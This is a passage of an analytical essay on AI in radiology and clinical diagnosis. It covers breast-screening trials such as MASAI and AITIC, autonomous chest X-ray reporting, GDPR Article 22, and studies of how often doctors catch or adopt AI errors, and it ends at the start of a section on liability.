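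European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. Two readers find about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. If the radiologists suspect cancer, the screening programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive.

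Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled round, usually within two years. They are typically more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, interval cancers included, that screening finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall.

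Human double reading has a fairly low sensitivity by this measure. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) counted 5,977 cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers, a sensitivity of 76.7 percent. But many interval cancers are not careless misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers and still judged them truly negative in 41 percent of cases.

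### MASAI: a radiologist reads every image

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist read every woman's images. Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest, about 92 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or higher the software also marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

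Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists who knew the score to recall fewer healthy women when it was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers found among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group, and the false positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

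In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

The difference in interval cancers (82 against 93) could be chance, so the trial shows only that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers could probably have been found at the next round without harm, and a few might never have caused problems. The rise in sensitivity therefore somewhat overstates the benefit.

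Article 22 does not prohibit this design as long as the single radiologist actually examines the images. To estimate the time saved, Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

### AITIC: nearly two thirds of the images go unread

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested letting the same version of Transpara clear low-risk mammograms alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial, AITIC, in Nature Medicine, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises it. The researchers assessed the images of each of the 31,301 women in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read them without AI. In the AI strategy, images scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist's review, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Every woman had the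 standard double reading, so none depended on the software alone.

The software cleared 19,917 examinations, and readings fell by 63.6 percent, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under the standard strategy. Recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent of women, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set.

Each strategy missed cancers that the other found. Two radiologists without AI missed 54, and the AI strategy missed 24. The software alone had cleared the images in 11 of those 24 cases, and radiologists using the software had missed the other 13. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 missed cancers with Transpara to 54 without it, which leaves out the 13. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

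But all 54 of the extra cancers were in images that radiologists read with the software's help, so the gain did not come from leaving images unread. If a radiologist had also read the low-risk images, the AI strategy could have found up to 11 more cancers, and no fewer.

Results from Germany also suggest that AI can raise detection without replacing radiologists. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists there independently read every mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among the 463,094 women in that study, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

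### The arithmetic for 100,000 women

If a programme screened 100,000 women as in AITIC, no radiologist would read the images of about 63,600 of them. Double reading would have found cancer in about 35 of these women. The programme would need about 72,700 readings instead of 200,000. At 50 readings an hour, this would free about 2,500 hours, or about 16 months of one radiologist's work.

The 35 cancers include only those that two radiologists would have found. More would surface later as interval cancers, which AITIC could not compare between the strategies because every woman went through both. Hovda and colleagues estimated the effect by running a different program, Vara, on old Norwegian examinations with known outcomes and calculating what would have happened if the images with the lowest scores had gone unread. The table converts their figures to 100,000 examinations and again assumes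 50 readings an hour.

| Share of images unread | Cancers among them that radiologists found | Cancers among them that radiologists missed too | Reading time freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 34 | 2,000 hours |
| 70% | 11 | 61 | 2,800 hours |
| 80% | 20 | 82 | 3,200 hours |
| 90% | 42 | 110 | 3,600 hours |

If the software alone cleared 70 percent of the images, it would give a normal result to about 72 women with cancer, but radiologists had also given 61 of them a normal result. Overall sensitivity would fall from 76.7 to 75.3 percent.

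The Norwegian loss of 11 cancers per 100,000 is much smaller than AITIC's 35, possibly in part because of the type of image. Nearly half the women in Córdoba had tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram, and nine of the 11 unread cancers there were in that group. The other two were among 17,333 women with ordinary mammograms, a rate of about 12 per 100,000, close to the Norwegian figure. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a threshold tested on one kind of image may not be safe for another.

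The table also shows that setting the threshold involves a value judgement. Raising the unread share from 50 to 70 percent frees 800 hours and misses eight or nine more cancers, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent frees another 800 hours but misses 31 more. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, write that it is still unclear how to set such a threshold.

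All these savings are relative to double reading, but Article 22 does not require a second radiologist. A programme that follows the MASAI design already achieves most of the time savings without conflicting with the GDPR. The only extra time the rule requires is for one radiologist to read each low-risk image. On AITIC's figures, that is about 1,270 hours per 100,000 women, or eight months of one radiologist's work.

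Reading low-risk images does find some cancers. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists reading alone found six cancers in 30,464 low-risk examinations, or one in about 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. For women with scores of 8 or 9, radiologists found one cancer in every 212 examinations, or about four hours of reading. A hundred hours per cancer is a lot, though perhaps not too much if radiologists are available, but it is a poor use of their time if riskier images have to wait.

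### ChestLink: normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

A hospital usually has only one radiologist read a chest X-ray. With ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, no radiologist has to read the normal ones. ChestLink reports and signs off normal X-rays of adults itself and sends all the others to a radiologist, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, from the imaging company Sectra. Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022, and Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink was the first product with a Class IIb CE certificate for analysing chest X-rays autonomously.

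ChestLink clears an X-ray only if it is highly confident, so it leaves most normal X-rays to the radiologist. In a British test, it cleared 9,821 X-rays, equivalent to 26.5 percent of the 37,048 that clinicians had called normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. It also called 426 X-rays normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. In a study at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, reported by AuntMinnie, ChestLink cleared 28 percent of the normal X-rays, but these were only 7.8 percent of all examinations because most patients had an abnormality.

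The software may save more time in primary care, where more patients are healthy. Oxipit reports a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8 percent for abnormal images and cleared 36.4 percent of the normal ones. About half the X-rays were normal, so the cleared ones made up roughly 18 percent of the total. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* reports a saving of 15 percent in its own sample and 8 to 17 percent in earlier studies.

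A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year might therefore leave 8,000 to 17,000 of them unread by a person. If the British error rate held, 12 to 26 of those would show something clinically important. The British test used clinicians' reports as the standard, and those can also be wrong, so some of the software's apparent errors may have been the clinicians'.

"Normal" is also harder to define for a chest X-ray than for a mammogram. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that studies differ on whether it includes harmless chronic changes. A result that is normal for one patient may also be worrying in another. Their example is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. The software may not have any information about such symptoms.

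### Is "no recall" a decision?

A decision by software alone not to recall a woman may seem to have no effect on her, because she goes home as she would have done after a normal reading by two radiologists. On AITIC's figures, double reading would have found a cancer in only about 1 in 1,800 of the women whose images went unread. By contrast, low SCHUFA scores led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

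This argument confuses the effect of a decision with the effect of replacing the person who makes it. A woman attends screening to find out whether she needs further tests. She gets the answer by letter, and it normally stands for about two years. Everyone would call a radiologist's decision not to recall her a medical decision, and it is hard to see why the same decision should stop being one when software makes it.

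It is less clear whether the effect is significant, because Article 22 does not specify how likely a serious effect has to be. As with a triage rank, it makes more sense to judge the system by the harm a wrong result can do, and on that basis "no recall" is significant. A court could instead say that a correct normal result barely affects anyone and that wrong ones are rare. But then the article would not apply because the software was usually right, and a woman whose cancer it missed would have no right to contest the result.

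Chest X-rays are a less clear case than screening, which involves no referring doctor. The doctor who asked for a chest X-ray may weigh the software's report with everything else known about the patient. If that doctor merely passes on the normal result, the software has in effect made the decision.

A screening programme that lets AI alone clear normal images needs the woman's explicit consent or a law that authorises it. Consent is more plausible in screening than in an emergency department, because a healthy woman can read the invitation at home and ask for a human to read her images.

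### The French conditions for unread images

In the February draft of the HAS–CNIL guide, Renner and colleagues accept that some software is good enough for a hospital to consider leaving its negative results unreviewed. But they conclude that doing so appears contrary to the current rules and exposes the hospital or the professional to legal risk. They think the risk is greater if the software replaces a well-established practice. This counts against AITIC's design, because double reading of mammograms is very well established.

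They do not want to rule the idea out for good, and they list conditions that would all have to be met. A hospital would have to:

- adapt the way it organises care to the software
- choose suitable software and set acceptable rates of false negatives and false positives
- monitor the false negatives over time, and what happens to patients with false positives

France would need an organised national strategy, especially for screening, that does not widen inequalities in care. Professional bodies and patient representatives would have to give their opinion. Renner and colleagues also want the country to consider no-fault compensation for patients harmed by wrong results. Meeting these conditions would not by itself provide the consent or the law that Article 22 requires.

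The hospital will probably find monitoring the hardest condition to meet. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays cleared by the software. This works reasonably well for chest X-rays, where disagreements are common, but badly for mammograms. If radiologists checked 5 percent of the unread images in a programme of 100,000 women, they would read about 3,200 images and, at AITIC's rate, expect to find fewer than two cancers. If the software missed twice as many cancers, they would expect to find three or four, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A programme can also match its results with a cancer registry, as the MASAI researchers did, but interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

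Elías-Cabot and colleagues also call for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software before radiologists in any programme stop reading the likely normal images, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

### The legal footing in other countries

Most of the large European projects avoid the problem by keeping radiologists involved in reading the images. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and in the MASAI design at least one radiologist reads each examination. Denmark's national programme uses AI-assisted double reading. In Germany, a binding national guideline provides for two independent readers, so a programme there could not simply copy the Swedish design, even though Article 22 would allow it.

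A CE mark shows that a device meets EU product rules for its intended use, but it does not give a hospital a legal basis for making solely automated decisions about patients. ChestLink's certificate covers autonomous analysis, yet an EU hospital that lets it sign off reports must still comply with Article 22. Transpara's certificate does not cover AITIC's design. ScreenPoint describes Transpara as a reading aid for physicians and warns against managing a patient solely on the basis of its analysis.

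Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is illegal in the United Kingdom regardless of data protection law, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report.

### A measured benefit or a necessary line?

Critics of the rule can point out that it does not address the harm caused by waiting. Nash and colleagues cite a 30 percent shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that had waited more than 30 days for a report. Such a delay is not an automated decision, so Article 22 does not cover it. In an EU hospital with a similar backlog, the rule could stop software from clearing an X-ray that then goes unread for a month. The trials' counts of missed disease also leave out any cancers that radiologists would have found sooner if they had had more time.

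Defenders of the rule can reply that software makes mistakes differently from people. Two radiologists often miss different things. ScreenPoint notes that 91 percent of the cancers missed by the AI strategy had been spotted by only one of the two readers. A program with a blind spot repeats the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, and AITIC's nine tomosynthesis cases may be an early example. Nash and colleagues also worry that if AI removes the normal images, radiologists who see only difficult cases will become more tired and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never properly acquire it.

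Autonomous AI also has little public support so far. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5 percent endorsed autonomous AI. People might answer differently if the alternative were a long wait. Still, screening programmes invite healthy people who have not asked for help, and depend on their trust. That is a good reason for a parliament to decide the matter openly, as Renner and colleagues want, instead of leaving it to hospitals and vendors.

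Waiting for such a decision seems tolerable for mammography, because programmes can already get the higher detection rate and most of the time savings with one radiologist per image, although that radiologist may not stay alert through 5,000 nearly always normal examinations. Waiting is harder to accept for chest X-rays that would otherwise go unread for weeks. A law could begin with those X-rays, on condition that radiologists check a sample and that any patient or doctor can ask for a human reading.

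## How often doctors catch the machine's errors

Requiring a doctor's involvement protects patients from faulty software only if the doctor usually notices and corrects wrong results. In 1992, the European Commission warned that people may give a computer's result too much weight. Researchers have since tested whether doctors catch errors, either by deliberately giving them wrong advice or by checking what they did when real software made a mistake.

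A doctor reviewing software's results can make two kinds of mistake. Automation bias leads her to accept a wrong result, such as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and she stops looking for one. She can also introduce an error by rejecting a correct result, which researchers call algorithm aversion when it comes from a general distrust of software. To measure both, a study needs to know the right answer in each case, what the software suggested and what the doctor decided. Hospitals seldom have all three, so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

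### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

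| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave mammograms the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

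These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors (12 in 40 cases) than real products do, and that no patient's care depended on the grades. The experiment also compared the radiologists' grades after wrong advice only with their grades after right advice, not with unaided grades, so it is unclear how many of these mammograms they would have misgraded anyway. It does show that experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

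### False alarms and silence

Whether doctors catch an error depends partly on whether the software has marked something harmless or missed something dangerous. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false alarms affected nine readers looking for bulges in the arteries on brain scans. For scans on which the software wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible, because a mark shows doctors where to look and experienced ones can recognise a harmless variation.

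When the AI misses a cancer, it marks nothing for the doctor to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen examinations on which the AI made many errors. But missed cancers are more worrying for patients than false alarms, because a false alarm usually leads to another test, whereas a patient whose cancer is missed goes home.

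Doctors may be misled about as easily by people as by AI. In another experiment cited by Sánchez, doctors received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Replacing the software with a colleague's opinion would therefore not remove the bias.

### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

Language models give a doctor a written diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered,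 while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

The doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This average covers all six cases, including the three in which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores in those three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the three cases where they occurred.

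The trial shows that doctors can follow bad advice even when they have time, training and the freedom to ignore it. It had no group without AI, so it did not test whether a chatbot with errors is worse than no chatbot.

### What happens to 1,000 answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's, which makes it possible to count both kinds of mistake. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks, and could keep or change their own answer. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could install on its own computers.

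The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of all 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. The table scales the results to 1,000 questions.

| | Per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers by physicians alone | 292 |
| Wrong answers by the AI alone | 125 |
| AI errors that the physicians avoided | 42 |
| AI errors that remained | 83 |
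| New errors, where the AI was right and the physician was not | 91 |
| Wrong answers by physicians using the AI (83 + 91) | 174 |

With the AI's help, the physicians made 118 fewer errors than they did alone, but 49 more than the AI did alone. They corrected a third of the AI's errors but introduced more than twice as many new errors as they corrected.

In all 42 cases where a physician avoided the AI's error, the physician had picked the right answer before seeing the AI's. On about 60 questions in 1,000, the physician's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, and no physician then found the right one. Physicians who started with the right answer still gave it up about a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

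In about nine out of ten of the 91 new errors, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one.

Whether a doctor's review reduces the total number of errors depends on how accurate the software is. In this study, the physicians avoided 33.7 percent of the AI's errors and spoiled 10.4 percent of its correct answers. At those rates, review reduces the total only if the AI is wrong more than about 24 percent of the time (0.337*e* > 0.104(1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate). Review is therefore less likely to help with a better model. GPT-5, running in the same system, answered 93 percent correctly on the larger set from which these questions came. The two rates would not stay fixed, though, since doctors who see many errors presumably become more suspicious.

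The calculation does not show that patients would be safer without doctors. An exam question has one right answer and includes all the information needed to find it, whereas a doctor seeing a patient can ask about something that nobody wrote down. The table also counts every error equally, although overlooking a melanoma is much worse than choosing the second-best cream. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the questions without AI, so some of the physicians' improvement may have come from thinking about them twice.

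### Doctors who overrule correct results

The best evidence on doctors rejecting correct advice comes from breast screening in London. In the NHS programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree, arbitrators decide whether to recall her. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader with software from Google, where several of the researchers work. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had cancer or later developed it.

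The pairs removed most of the false alarms. The software or the first reader had flagged 11.8 percent of the women without cancer for recall, and arbitration cut this to 3.2 percent, sparing roughly 3,900 women a needless recall.

But the pairs also dismissed the software's recall of 93 women who did have cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Doctors had found only 13 of these cancers at the original screening, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round three years later. Arbitration reduced the share of all interval cancers in the study that were flagged for recall from 32 percent, flagged by the software and the first reader together, to 9 percent. Screening with the software was about as accurate as screening with two human readers. Human review removed most of the earlier detection that the software might have offered.

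The pairs sometimes had a reason to reject the software's recalls. The researchers could check where the software had placed its marks for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 cases it had not marked the cancer. Recalling these women would have been correct, but a careful reader who looked at the marked spot would have found nothing there. In 24 cases, however, the software had marked only the cancer. It is also uncertain how many of the 93 cancers further tests would have confirmed if the women had come back.

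Human review clearly benefited most patients in this study. Whether it was worth the missed cancers depends on how one weighs avoiding about 40 needless recalls against missing one cancer that doctors might have found earlier. Article 22 gives no guidance on that choice, because it treats the reviewer's decision as the safeguard whatever she decides.

### AI alone and doctors with AI

Several trials have compared doctors, doctors with AI and AI by itself. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors complex written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues repeated the exercise with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed.

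| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be compared across rows. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI could also be due to chance. Still, the doctors did not beat the AI in any row. A later trial by Goh's group, on choosing treatment rather than diagnosis, had a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

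Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, looked at why doctors using AI do worse than AI alone. They adapted 100 cases from real requests by generalists, such as family doctors, for a specialist's advice, and had 101 American generalists write plans for some of them. Doctors who could chat with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors with conventional resources, but many AI systems did better still by themselves. The transcripts show that the doctors often left out good recommendations the model had given them. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case.

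If the doctors had added all the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone, so the doctors contributed things that the model had missed. The gap may also be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the scoring counted any step that a plan did not mention as an omission. This penalises a busy doctor who takes a follow-up appointment for granted and doesn't write it down.

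In the same research, omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors in the AI systems' own advice. A doctor reading a sensible but incomplete plan faces the same difficulty as a radiologist looking at an unmarked image. The doctor can check each recommendation, find it sound, and still not think of a missing test.

### Where the combination works well

There are also settings in which doctors rarely adopt the software's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 percent. Accuracy fell after AI use in 32 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 of these, equal to a tenth of the AI's errors, to a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction. Accuracy improved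 more often than it fell.

In colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, the software cannot work alone. It draws a box around a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor looks more closely. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In breast screening, radiologists in the MASAI trial also found more cancers when they used AI.

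Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. Looking at a boxed area takes a second or two, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but the idea fits the results so far. But it does not explain the eye-tracking study, in which readers overlooked cancers in easily inspected images because the software had not marked them.

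Experiments can overstate or understate how many errors doctors catch in clinical work. When a third or half of the suggestions are wrong, a doctor in an experiment has more chances to become suspicious than a radiologist whose software errs once in several hundred images. She also isn't tired from a night shift, and nobody interrupts her, so doctors may catch fewer errors in practice. But a doctor treating real patients can examine them and look at old images, she knows that somebody could be hurt, and other staff may notice a mistake. Large trials with real patients were mostly designed to measure benefits, as Sánchez notes, so the shortage of strong evidence of harm does not prove that harm is rare.

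### Remedies that researchers have tested

When the mammography experiment was published, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is, teaching them how it produces its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA. Other researchers have since tested several such ideas.

Explanations of the software's results have so far done little to help doctors catch its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of its result. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software. The heatmaps made radiologists accept its diagnoses faster, whether the diagnoses were right or wrong.

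Citations to medical sources had a similar effect. In 25 cases, a physician had the right answer, the AI had a wrong one, and the physician thought none of the AI's sources supported the wrong answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of these cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for the AI's. Still, a passage about the right disease can probably look like proof even if it does not answer the question.

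A confidence display has had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial with planted errors, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light signalling confidence for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The trial cannot show which of the two displays helped.

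Ratings by three other language models set the colour of the traffic light, so a second opinion from different software was part of what helped the doctors. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues had AI systems review each other's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own company's work, presumably because their mistakes overlapped less. But a green light on a wrong answer would probably make the doctor even less likely to question it.

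Another proposal is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this by having some doctors write down their assessment first and others read the AI's first. The order made no significant difference overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This evidence against the proposal is weaker than it seems. The AI was usually right, so doctors who followed it closely scored well, and the trial did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them. When the doctor went first, the AI read the doctor's assessment before giving its own, which appears to have influenced its answer. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. In a fair test, neither would see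 the other's answer before giving its own.

### Do doctors lose the skill to disagree?

A doctor who relies on software for years may become a worse check on it. The first direct evidence came in 2025 from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 after it.

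If AI caused the whole decline, then in one examination in 17 the doctor missed an adenoma that the same doctor would have found a few months earlier. But the researchers did not assign the examinations at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

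A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

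The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, which did not improve their results while they had it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

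Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at catching the software's errors. A decline in how many growths doctors find without help makes this plausible, because a doctor who no longer searches the whole screen will miss what the software fails to mark. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital, even if the loss is temporary, because its doctors will normally keep using the software.

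### What makes a review effective

Giving doctors more time helps them catch errors only up to a point. A radiologist with no time to look at an image cannot catch the machine's mistake in reading it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. But the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and many still followed the planted errors.

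Having something to compare the result with seems to matter more. The dermatologists caught the AI's mistakes only on questions they had already answered correctly. In a hospital, the comparison could be the doctor's own reading of the image, a physical examination or a conversation with the patient. A doctor who has only the text the software was given, and reads it after seeing the software's conclusion, has much less to check that conclusion against. Hospitals could require doctors to form their own view first where a missed disease would be most dangerous, and rely on the software's marks elsewhere.

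A doctor needs to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes, and she can't learn this from her own patients. Sánchez describes a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors could see that many alerts were wrong, but no single doctor could see how many patients had developed sepsis without one. The hospital has to measure how often the software misses cases and tell its staff. Telling nurses that the alert often misses sepsis, and that they should therefore keep taking temperatures, is more useful than a general warning about automation bias.

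Finally, doctors need to find out when they were wrong. Chanda and colleagues never told their physicians which answers were correct, and much clinical work is similar. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not hear about it until two years later, if at all. If her hospital mixed old images with known outcomes into her work, it could tell her the same day whether she had read them correctly, and could also measure her error rate. None of these experiments tested whether such feedback makes doctors better at catching errors, which would be a good subject for the next trial.

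Article 22 does not specifically require any of these measures. A doctor's involvement can be legally meaningful even if she fails to catch two-thirds of the software's errors, as the dermatologists did.

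## Who is liable when the decision is wrong

When a doctor misses the software's mistake, whether the patient gets compensation depends mostly on national liability law, much of which is older than medical AI.

Suppose a carpenter falls on his hand and goes to an emergency department. Software detects no fracture on his wrist X-ray. The doctor looks at the image, agrees and sends him home with a bandage. But he has broken his scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures often do not show on the first X-ray. The bone fails to heal, so he needs an operation. He cannot work for seven months and never recovers his full grip.

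### Four kinds of responsibility

People could mean four different things by asking who is responsible for the carpenter's injury.

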